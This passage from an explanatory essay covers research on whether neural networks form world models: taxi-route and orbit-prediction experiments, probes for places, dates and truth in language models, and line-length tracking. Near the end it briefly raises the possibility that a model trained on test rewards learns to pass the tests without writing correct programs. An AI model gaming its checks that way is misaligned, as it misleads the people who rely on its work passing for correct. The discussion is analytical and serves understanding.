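Intersections that allow the same moves tend to have similar codes. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by which moves are legal there, and 91% of the codes were closer to the average code of their own group than to that of any other group. This limits the damage when the network confuses two intersections. If both allow only north and east, its next move will still be legal, and the earlier positions can help it recover its place afterwards. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlapping codes can also reinforce each other when their features tend to occur together.

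The network gives similar codes to corners with the same legal moves, and *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes a similar tendency in Othello. This grouping is weaker support for the abstraction view than it looks, because the codes aren't identical and the network can tell almost every intersection apart. The end token is legal only at the destination, so two corners with the same legal moves now will generally allow different continuations later. Merging them would raise the loss, so, as with the walker on a grid, both the abstraction view and the recovery view predict that a good enough network will keep them separate.

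The taxi routes can show the order in which these distinctions appear. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network through training. After 3,000 steps, the codes already gave the right set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections could be identified reliably. After 300,000 steps, 99.6% could be. The early network mostly sorted intersections by what the taxi could do next, so the abstraction view describes it well, while the recovery view fits the finished network better. The early grouping still shapes the finished map, in which clusters of codes match the sets of legal moves much better than they match neighbourhoods.

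*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mixture in different layers of one network. The network was trained on random walks through four-by-four grids whose squares had new names in every sequence, so it had to work out each map from the walk. Its middle layers arranged the squares by their coordinates, but its last layers grouped them by the available moves, with the central squares in a single cluster. The transformers in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* likewise encoded position in earlier layers and a coarser description near the output. A network can therefore contain both a map and an abstraction of it, and a probe may find either depending on the layer.

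### A bad map or a good map badly used

Output tests can't show whether the network makes an illegal turn because it represents a street that doesn't exist or because it represents the taxi at a different corner, where that turn is legal. The route looks the same either way. Vafa and colleagues' control with random errors doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because the rest of each altered route still follows the true map. A network with the wrong position for the taxi may keep giving directions for another part of the city, so one mistake could produce several false streets.

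The compression score also depends heavily on how strict the test is. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold for an allowed token from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk network's score rose to 0.79, and the network still distinguished different states almost perfectly. At a much lower threshold, too many tokens counted as allowed, and the network's recall fell to 0.11. The test is also strict because all 30 continuations must pass. If each had an independent 98% chance of passing, only about 55% of pairs would pass.

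But the failures still matter even with a good map inside the network, because the network can still direct a taxi to turn where there is no street. Vafa and colleagues hoped that someone could obtain a map of a city just by training a network on routes. Beckmann and colleagues needed the true map to find the network's codes, so their success doesn't show that anyone could extract an unknown map in the same way. They also chose the layer where each measurement worked best.

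If a world model is a representation that a network uses for prediction, the random-walk network has one. Its states are almost all distinct, most of the streets between them can be recovered, and edits to its position change its moves as they should. Beckmann and colleagues add that it meets a philosophical requirement that a system exploit the match between its representation and the world. However, the network can't reliably keep track of its position on the map in unfamiliar conditions.

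The networks trained on efficient routes are a different matter, and here the internal tests largely support Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion:

| Measure | Shortest | Shortest with delays | Random walks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersections identified reliably | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleporting usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection predicted by probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
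| Median error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

These networks track direction reasonably well but represent the street map poorly. The shortest-path network also shows why relying on probes alone is risky. A linear probe identified the taxi's position 92% of the time, but edits based on that probe produced the right move in only about a fifth of cases.

The amount of training doesn't explain the whole difference. The network trained on routes with delays processed 8.4 billion tokens, counting repeated passes, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk network. The kind of route probably matters more. Baumgartner and colleagues also trained a network to write shortest routes on their grids, and it developed no clear map. It was perfect on the task it was trained on but found only 3.6% of the routes from one edge to the other of a slightly larger grid.

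Random walks take the taxi to places a sensible driver would avoid, so a network can't predict them well just by assuming that each turn leads toward the destination. Most writing resembles the efficient routes because it has a purpose and leaves many possibilities unexplored. The random-walk network shows that next-token prediction can produce a detailed map, but training on ordinary text may be much less likely to produce one in a language model.

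## Whether a model of planetary orbits has learned the law of gravity

Manhattan has only one street layout, so a network's map of it is either right or wrong. Planetary orbits are a harder case, because two quite different theories predict them equally well. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus:

r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos θ)

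Here r is the planet's distance from the sun, θ is its angle from the point of closest approach, a is half the ellipse's long axis, and e measures how stretched the ellipse is. With a rule for the planet's speed, this predicts its position very accurately, but it doesn't explain why the orbit is an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained it with a force between any two masses:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Kepler's ellipses follow from the law of gravity when a planet and its sun are alone. The law also covers cases that the ellipses don't, such as tides, the path of a spacecraft to the Moon, and the small disturbances that planets cause in each other's orbits. A network that predicts orbits could be using either Kepler's ellipses or the law of gravity, and only its predictions in new conditions would show which.

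### A network that predicts orbits

Keyon Vafa, who also led the taxi study, used this contrast in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, written with Peter Chang and two colleagues. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and one star of between half and five times the sun's mass. Each training sequence lists positions as x and y coordinates, at intervals of a week or six months. To turn the coordinates into tokens, they divided each axis into 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide.

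A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict next tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 1/6,000 that of a baseline that assumes the planet does not move.

The researchers left out the planets' pull on each other and generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Newton's law implies the same orbits, so nothing in the data favours it over the ellipses. A network could represent no force and still recover the process that produced these sequences.

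### The inductive-bias probe

Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner has to favour some rules over others when it generalises, and this preference is called its inductive bias. Vafa, Chang and colleagues reason that a network with a world model should favour rules that depend on the state of the world. Their inductive-bias probe tests this by fine-tuning a network (training it a little further) on small, made-up tasks. The labelling test on Othello boards was one case of this probe.

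Their simplest world is a walker on a row of five squares who can step left, step right or stay put. Starting from the first square, "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to the second. As with the Othello boards, the researchers labelled the squares at random and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled sequences, repeating this for 100 sets of labels. If φ(x) is the state that sequence x leads to, and m(x) is the label the fine-tuned network predicts, the two scores are:

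Same-state score = P[ m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

Different-state score = 1 − P[ m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

On both scores, 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The move the transformer rated most likely was always legal, but the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for treating different squares differently. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 after the same next-token training, so the transformer's low scores can't be due to next-token prediction alone.

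The transformer's different-state score was lower for pairs of the three middle squares, which all allow the same moves, than for pairs of squares that allow different moves (0.63 compared with 0.71). The corresponding scores for Othello boards were 0.46 and 0.625, and all five kinds of network tested showed a gap in both worlds. The researchers take this as further evidence that networks group states by their legal next moves. But the middle squares are also closer together, 1.3 steps apart on average compared with 2.3 for the other pairs, so a general tendency to confuse neighbours would also produce a gap. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably also have many discs in common.

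An orbit has no finite list of states. Its Newtonian state consists of six numbers: the two masses, and two coordinates each for relative position and velocity. The made-up tasks were to predict weighted sums of these numbers. For each pair of inputs, the researchers measured how alike the network's predictions were, averaged over the tasks D:

I(x, x′) = −E_D [ (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))² ]

They compared this with the result for an "oracle", a simple model that received the six numbers directly. The two results should agree if the network generalises from the Newtonian state, but they agreed poorly. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

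The probe can only compare a network with a world model that someone has already specified. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa therefore describes it as a test bed for problems whose true model we know.

### Five laws of gravity

The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. They gave it the orbits of our solar system, with the true force at 1% of the positions, and it predicted the force at the other positions poorly.

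This failure is strange because the right answer is simple for most planets in our solar system. Their orbits are nearly circular, and the researchers scaled the forces so that the strongest on each orbit had a length of 1, so the force is close to an arrow of fixed length that points at the sun. A network that used Kepler's ellipses would also need the direction of the sun, so learning Kepler's theory instead of Newton's can't explain the result. The problem must lie either in how the network represents positions or in how fine-tuning uses that representation.

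Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the predictions. They ran it on five samples, which they called galaxies:

| Sample | Recovered formula for the force |
| --- | --- |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
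| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't include the distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was run on the oracle's predictions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

The result is good evidence that the predictions follow no simple law, but not that they follow five different ones, because each galaxy was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set. A network that used different laws for different kinds of orbit would show much the same mixture in every draw. More likely, no short formula matched the predictions well, and the search fitted chance patterns in each sample.

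The comparison with the oracle is also unfair in one respect. A planet's mass cancels out of its own motion:

m₂ · acceleration = G m₁m₂ / r², so acceleration = G m₁ / r²

A light planet and a heavy one therefore follow practically the same orbit, provided both are much lighter than the star. The oracle received the planet's mass, but the transformer received only positions, which barely depend on that mass. The fine-tuning data partly made up for this by including two correct forces from each test orbit.

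A further experiment addresses the objection better. The researchers trained another transformer on pairs of bodies of similar mass, with positions measured from their common centre of mass. The heavier body stays closer to that centre, so the ratio of the masses can be calculated from the two orbits. The results were just as poor. The recovered law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, is wrong, though the force does increase with one mass and decrease with distance.

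The researchers also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose language models from 2025. In each prompt, they gave the model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that these values were forces, and asked for the rest. Most answers were poor, and the formulas recovered from them depended on a single mass and not on distance. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so they had failed to recognise a case of it. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

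### Three changes to the set-up

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in how Vafa's team had set up the problem. They began with the tokens. Each bin has its own vector, which starts out random, so two neighbouring bins are initially as unrelated as any other two. In the trained network that Vafa's team had released, a linear probe on these vectors explained only 86% of the variation in the coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

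In experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the probe's unexplained variation depended on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

With twice as many bins, the network therefore needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. The paper argues that a poor map rules out a world model, since a network can't calculate a force without an accurate distance. But these vectors are only the input to the first layer, and a network that predicts the next position so precisely must work out fine differences in position somewhere.

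They replaced the tokens with coordinates given as ordinary numbers and trained the network to predict the next pair by minimizing squared error. But then, when the network generated a whole orbit, small errors built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training while keeping the target exact, which taught the network to correct small errors. With the right amount of noise, it was more accurate than the best token-based network at every size of training set. Without noise, it could do worse on large training sets, which may be why Vafa's team had found that tokens worked better.

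Their third change was to the context length, the number of earlier positions the network can use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives the next position from the last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

Here r is the planet's position relative to the star, and M is the star's mass. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for the force and for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse. The best probes explained these shares of the variation:

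| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. The longer context also gave more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So when the network could use the whole history, training led it towards Kepler's theory. The researchers could decode the force precisely only when they removed most of the history.

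### What a decodable force shows

It is less surprising than it seems that a probe can find the force in the short-context network. The equation for the next position can be rearranged to give the force per unit of the planet's mass:

force ≈ [ r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt) ] / Δt²

The bracket is a weighted sum of the network's two inputs and its correct output. If the activations contain all three, a linear probe can approximate the force's x and y components, at least when the step is short compared with the orbit. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's checks against trivial findings were meant to exclude representations that a network almost has to learn for its task, and this representation of force is close to being one of them.

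Liu and colleagues also gave every star the same mass, with GM = 1, so the force per unit mass depends only on the planet's position. In the earlier study the stars' masses varied. Two positions aren't enough to determine a star's mass, so a network trained on that data would need a context of at least three positions to predict the next one.

The evidence that the network is Newtonian comes entirely from linear probes. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) warns that a probe can be accurate even when some other structure governs the network's behaviour out of distribution. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrate this simply with a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They kept a perfect record of the current state but added errors to the rule for how it changes. Probes still recovered the state perfectly,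 although predictions over many steps went wrong. Liu and colleagues didn't edit the force in the activations or test their network with the inductive-bias probe, so the network may not generalise any better than the one it was meant to improve on.

They found the force only in networks that predicted numbers instead of tokens, so their results don't show that a token-based network would represent it with a better setup. The results do make it hard to blame prediction in general for the original failure, and work on video supports this. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six video models to predict how a hanging object swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling, without building any physical law into the training objective. A real pendulum takes 7.1% longer per swing at 60° than at 10°. This and related effects made up only 0.74% of the swing's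 squared displacement in the training videos, yet five of the six models reproduced the longer swing time after seeing two seconds of correct motion.

When the models instead started from a single still frame, only one of the five succeeded, in three runs out of four. Another left the object hanging motionless at 60°, although it had made the object swing correctly when given two seconds of motion. A model can evidently follow a law and still fail a test of it because it hasn't inferred the current state. The force tests on orbits can't distinguish this failure from a failure to learn the law. A network could also fail them despite having both the law and the state, if a few examples aren't enough to train it to output the force.

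### Whether fine-tuning is a fair test

The idea behind the inductive-bias probe is sound, because what a network already represents affects how easily it learns something new. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small transformer first learned arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. New wrap-around values were then noticeably harder for it to learn if they shared no prime factors with the old ones.

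But a network can fail the probe and still contain much of the relevant information. In the Othello experiments, next-token training didn't raise the transformer's scores on the probe. Yet when Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained transformer to judge which colour had more discs on the board, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one with no earlier training on the game. Pretraining had taught it something useful about the board that the probe's random labels didn't reveal.

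The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. As the number of labelled Othello examples rose from 10 to 500, the transformer's different-state score rose from 0.36 to 0.85, while its same-state score fell from 0.86 to 0.58. It is not obvious how many examples should be used to judge whether the transformer has a world model.

The oracle for the orbits shows that a learner with only the Newtonian state can do the task. But a transformer's activations contain many other features that can fit a few examples equally well. A better comparison would be a transformer trained to report the six numbers and then fine-tuned in the same way. If it also failed, the test would be too strict to show that the original network lacked the state. Without that comparison, the probe shows only that the network doesn't readily generalise from the Newtonian state, which makes it less useful for studying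 gravity.

### Whether Kepler's model is false

Liu thinks a network with a Keplerian model still has a valid world model. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu points out that people can predict a ball's path by continuing its curve, without solving Newton's equations. Several theories can fit the same observations, and only more varied observations can distinguish between them.

The orbits in Liu and colleagues' experiments illustrate this. When the star's mass is known, the planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it. Conversely, the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine its position and velocity. A Keplerian model can therefore distinguish every state of this small world and compute the correct next one. The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* refers to "the veridical world model", apparently meaning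 Newton's, but Kepler's can be just as veridical as a description of states and how they follow one another.

The Newtonian and Keplerian models differ in which interventions they cover. If someone adds a second star, Newton's law still applies, because the forces from the two stars add up. The Keplerian model, an ellipse around a single star, can't be used to predict where the planet will go. It fits the orbits in the training data but is less general, and no amount of extra data of the same kind would lead a network to replace it.

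Liu suggests more varied tasks as one way to favour Newton's theory, since continuing a curve fails for chaotic motion while the force law still holds. This fits Zhang and colleagues' theorem, in which a network benefits more from computing the true hidden variables when many tasks can share them. Training on a mixture of single, double and triple stars would make the force law useful in a way it wasn't in either orbit study. Systems of four stars would then test whether the network had learned it.

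## What models trained on ordinary text represent about places, dates and truth

Researchers who train a network on games, taxi routes or orbits know the correct state at every step, so they can compare that state with the network's activations. Nobody has a full description of the world behind the text on the internet, but anyone can look up facts about places and dates, such as the latitude of a city or the year a song came out.

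### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They gave the models the names of about 40,000 places around the world, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and also trained probes to predict when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when *The New York Times* published a headline.

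For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the results on names that the probes had not seen were:

| Names | Variation explained | Ranking error | Ranking error, region or period held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| US places | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| New York City places | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
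| Headlines | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

A place's ranking error is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Guessing would give 0.5. Larger models had more accurate maps and timelines. Asking for the location in the prompt made almost no difference, so the models seem to retrieve the location whenever a name appears.

The last column addresses the concern that the map's geometry came from the probes rather than the model. Suppose the activations contained only a separate label for each country. A probe could learn from its training data which latitude and longitude go with the label for France, and then place every French town in the middle of France. The result would look like a map even though the activations contained no geometry.

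Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. The error more than doubled but stayed far below chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the model represents position, because it could also have labels for larger regions that cross borders. The evidence for dates is more convincing, because leaving out a century hardly changed the error. A probe with only a separate label for each century would have no basis for dating the missing one. The evidence is weakest for New York, where the error for a missing borough came close to chance.

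Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether a model uses this information. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they found a single neuron whose activity rose and fell with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they gave the model sentences that broke off after "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron at different values, the predicted decade changed. They don't claim that these representations amount to a causal model of the world. On Andreas's scale, the representations are a map and a timeline rather than an orrery, because they have no moving parts.

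### Above, below and to the left

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested whether a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 represents space on a smaller scale, in sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the relation between the objects almost perfectly, but this proves little because the sentence states the relation outright. The result fails one of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's checks, since a simple probe on the input would succeed too.

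The arrangement of the relations is more informative. If a network represents space by directions, "above" and "below" should be exactly opposite. In one of the later layers, they were 63° away from being opposite. "In front" and "behind" were 84° away, so that pair was almost unrelated. When Tehenan and colleagues kept only the three dimensions in which the relations varied most, the gaps shrank to 12° and 6°. In those dimensions, adding the vectors for "above" and "right" also gave nearly the vector for a position diagonally above and to the right. The average gap for such pairs was 6°, compared with 67° in the full activations.

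So the activations contain a tidy three-dimensional arrangement, along with much else that the projection removes. The result for diagonals also has a simpler explanation. A description of a diagonal position contains both direction words, so a network that only added up word vectors would produce much the same pattern. Tehenan and colleagues report that adding a relation's vector to the activations steers the model's answers. But they counted an answer as a success if it contained the right word, and a network could switch words without moving anything in an internal space. A harder test would use positions that the text doesn't state. For example, the text could put a book to the left of a cup and the cup above a table, and the test would cover where the book is relative to the table.

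### Maps from word statistics

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their maps as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) showed that simple statistics can produce such maps.

Their theory concerns word embedding models, which preceded today's language models and give each word one fixed vector. These models learn only from which words occur near each other. Each pair of words has a score, roughly the pointwise mutual information from Huh and colleagues' proof, which is high when the words occur together more often than by chance. Training finds vectors whose dot products match these scores as closely as possible.

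Suppose the score is 1 for a season paired with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons, and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors match the scores exactly:

| Season | Vector |
| --- | --- |
| Winter | (0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| Spring | (0.71, 0, 0.71) |
| Summer | (0.71, −0.71, 0) |
| Autumn | (0.71, 0, −0.71) |

The first number is the same for every season. The other two place the seasons at the corners of a square, in calendar order, although the training data included no calendar. The only requirement was that the score for two seasons depend solely on how far apart they were. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry and found that the months and years in Wikipedia follow it closely.

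They proved that under this symmetry the vectors consist of waves. For the months, if the scores fade exponentially with distance, the vector for time of year x is, up to a constant factor:

[ a₁ cos k₁x, a₁ sin k₁x, a₂ cos k₂x, a₂ sin k₂x, … ],  with aₙ ≈ √( 2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²) )

Here kₙ is the frequency of a wave that repeats n times a year, and σ measures how slowly the scores fade. The size aₙ of each wave shrinks as its frequency rises, so the wave that repeats once a year dominates and arranges the months in a circle. The faster waves add ripples to the circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, and places form a curved sheet. A linear probe can recover a date by adding up waves to approximate a straight line, and each additional wave makes the date more precise.

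Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in embeddings they trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, and also in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For the American states, a simple formula based only on distance roughly predicted how the main components of both sets of vectors vary across the country. The researchers found the shapes by looking for the directions in which the vectors varied most. This method uses no coordinates or dates, so it can't have supplied the geometry, which helps with Gurnee and Tegmark's worry about probes.

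They also changed the statistics so that any two months occurred together exactly as often as chance would predict, which removed all direct information about the months' order. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle, in the right order, because other words provided the information. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". Statistics for the twelve months and only ten such seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but statistics for the months and number words, which have no season, were not.

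### Whether such a map is true

This explanation supports the sceptical view in one respect. A word embedding model arranges the months in a circle even though it can't draw inferences from a sentence, so the same circle in a large language model is no evidence of anything more sophisticated.

It doesn't follow that the map is false. Karkada and colleagues explain the pattern with a hidden variable t, the time of year, which makes each word i more or less likely:

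P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

The function g is largest when t is the word's own season, tᵢ. After averaging over the year, the score for two words depends only on the gap between their seasons, and this symmetry produces the circle. Seasons affect what people write, so a network that matches the statistics recovers something that helped produce the text. The correlations in this case contain the map, so the sceptics' contrast between holding correlations and representing the world is much weaker.

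But the map is accurate only to the extent that distance in the text matches distance in the world. The curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has many articles about them. In word embeddings, "May" is out of place because "may" is also a common verb. Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits, so its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually alike. These are faults in a model of time or the calendar, though some accurately reflect the text. A port that writers mention mostly alongside distant trading partners would presumably be misplaced on such a map.

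The same mechanism works for fictional places. Gurnee and Tegmark cite Louwerse and Benesh, who found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. A network could therefore have good maps of both Middle-earth and France, and the maps alone wouldn't show which place is real.

Karkada and colleagues proved their results for word embeddings, and they acknowledge that large language models also adapt to context. In Gemma 2, when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer. They also cite evidence that language models use such structures to calculate, for instance, which month comes five months after November. This ability is still far from a causal model of the seasons, which would include the tilt of the Earth's axis and could be used to predict what would happen if the tilt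 changed.

### Counting the characters in a line

Much source code and many old emails have a maximum line width. To predict where lines end in such text, a network has to track the length of the current line, although its input doesn't include the width of each token. Word statistics can't directly explain this running length, because no word in the text stands for it and it changes with every token.

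Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. In one example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current line has 42, leaving room for eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

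The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve. For counts from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the average activations. The curve is a compromise between giving each count its own dimension, which would take 150 dimensions, and placing all the counts along a straight line, which would either put neighbouring counts too close together or require very large activations for the high counts.

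The curve also makes it easy to compare the length of the current line with the width of earlier lines. The model represents that width on a second curve, and some attention heads rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads respond strongly when the current line is almost full. Several heads do this at different distances from the edge, and together they estimate the space left fairly precisely. Near the end of the network, the model represents the space left and the length of the likely next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

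Gurnee and colleagues tested this by changing the model's activations. Erasing the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Replacing the activations for a count of 42 characters with those for other counts changed whether the model started a new line. The experiments on places provide weaker evidence that a large model uses a representation.

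Researchers can calculate the true character count exactly from the text, just as they can calculate the state of an Othello board. Like a program that wraps text, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the next word, but its count is less precise. Its first layer estimates the count partly by multiplying the number of tokens by about four, the average token length, and then correcting for long and short tokens. Probes that read the count one layer later were typically off by about five characters.

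Training on next-word prediction directly rewards an accurate count, because a wrong count soon leads to a wrong token. Exact positions in New York rarely affect the next word this directly, which may be one reason Llama 2's map of the city was so poor. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on models with public weights, found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

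### True statements and reliable writers

Whether a statement is true usually depends on the world outside the text, unlike the length of a line, which is a fact about the text itself. Training text contains both true and false statements, and a good predictor has to predict both.

Even so, several teams have found that linear probes can separate true statements from false ones across very different topics, such as arithmetic and capital cities. To explain this, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a writer who has said that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. Detecting falsehoods in a text therefore helps a network predict what comes next.

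They tested whether this is enough to produce a representation of truth. Each training sequence contained two facts, such as "The capital of France: Paris. Churchill's nationality: British", written as four tokens. With probability ρ, both answers were correct. Otherwise, both were random. A network that has memorised the correct answers and can tell which kind of sequence it is reading reduces its loss on the second answer, when there are many possible answers, by:

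H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit if half the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

When 99% of its training sequences were true, a network with a single attention layer learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 steps, it had memorised the facts and gave the correct answer regardless of the preceding text. After about 7,500 steps, a linear probe suddenly became able to distinguish true contexts from false ones, and at about the same time the network became less confident in the memorised answer after a falsehood.

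The mechanism compares the text the network is given with what it has memorised. The vectors for "capital of France" and "Paris" point in roughly opposite directions along their main dimension, so they largely cancel when the network averages them. The vectors for "capital of France" and "Rome" cancel less. The network then rescales every vector to a standard length. When more has cancelled, rescaling enlarges the rest of the vector more, including the part that favours the memorised answer to the second question, so the network assigns that answer a higher probability after a true statement.

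These results also bear on the abstraction view, because Dalla Riva's formula implies that a network may drop a distinction that saves very little loss. The truth code still formed when only one sequence in a thousand was false, though it took longer, and it didn't form when no sequences were false. At least in this small network, a saving of about 0.011 bits on one token, by the formula above, was enough for the code to form.

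It is less clear whether ordinary text provides the reward. Ravfogel and colleagues measured it in 2,913 news articles whose events were labelled for factuality. About 2% of the events were "certain-false", and two events from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as chance would predict. But "certain-false" here means that the text presents an event as not having happened. "The talks did not take place" would count, although the sentence may well be true. The figures show that reports of non-events cluster together, which does not quite show that falsehoods do.

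Their test of Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, is more direct. They asked it to complete sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences of this kind, the probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. They then calculated the difference between the model's average activations for true and false statements and added a multiple of it to the activations at one layer. This made the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. So the model still had the fact after reading false sentences, but had shifted towards text in which people get such facts wrong.

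### Whose beliefs the network represents

In this small test, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often in training, and the false answers are random, but in real text many people repeat the same falsehoods. For "Paris is the capital of France", the truth, the most common claim and the claim a careful writer would make are all the same, so a probe trained on such sentences can't show which of them the network represents. They differ for a popular myth, or for a discovery that contradicts most of what people have written.

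The hidden variable in the experiment also describes the source of the text, namely whether the writer of a given sequence gets facts right. Ravfogel and colleagues relate their hypothesis to earlier work on "personas", in which language models learn to represent kinds of writer, some truthful and some not. This fits janus's idea that the goal of prediction is realism, not truth. Unlike some of that earlier work, the small test gave the network no clues from style or vocabulary, so the network had to use its stored facts to infer whether the writer was accurate.

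A network may well need to represent both the facts and what people believe about them. Suppose a bridge in a story collapses overnight, and in the morning a cart driver who hasn't heard the news sets off for market. The network needs to represent his belief that the bridge is standing to predict which road he takes, and the bridge's actual state to predict what happens when he reaches it. Representing one situation along with each character's mistakes about it would be simpler than learning a separate version of reality for every character.

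That is a good reason to expect the network to distinguish facts from beliefs within a text, but it doesn't show that the network has a single record of what is true in the world. The collapsed bridge is a fact only in the story, and a network that predicts a fantasy novel needs to treat dragons as real in that novel. The network may therefore represent what is true in the current text, with the actual world as the usual default.

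It is hard to say what a pretrained model itself believes, because the same weights predict text from both encyclopaedias and conspiracy forums, and pretraining doesn't mark either as the model's own views. Post-training teaches the model to write mostly as one speaker, a helpful assistant. It then makes more sense to ask whether the model represents something as true while the assistant says something else.

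### Rewards for correct answers

Post-training could also change what a model represents about the world. Predicting text trains a network to match what the writer wrote, mistakes included, whereas developers can reward a model for solving a mathematics problem or writing a program that passes its tests, which favors the right answer even if most writers would get it wrong. A model that runs a program and reads the output also sees the actual result of an intervention it chose, rather than someone's opinion about it. By Dalla Riva's argument about post-training, such tasks should give a model more reason to keep distinctions that only slightly improve its predictions of ordinary text. But the reward depends on how good the check is, and a model might learn what passes the tests instead of what makes a program correct.

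Li, Cao and Cheung's planning experiments offer some indirect support, since their model came to represent information about colours only when its task required it. But the model learned from worked solutions, not from rewards or tool feedback.

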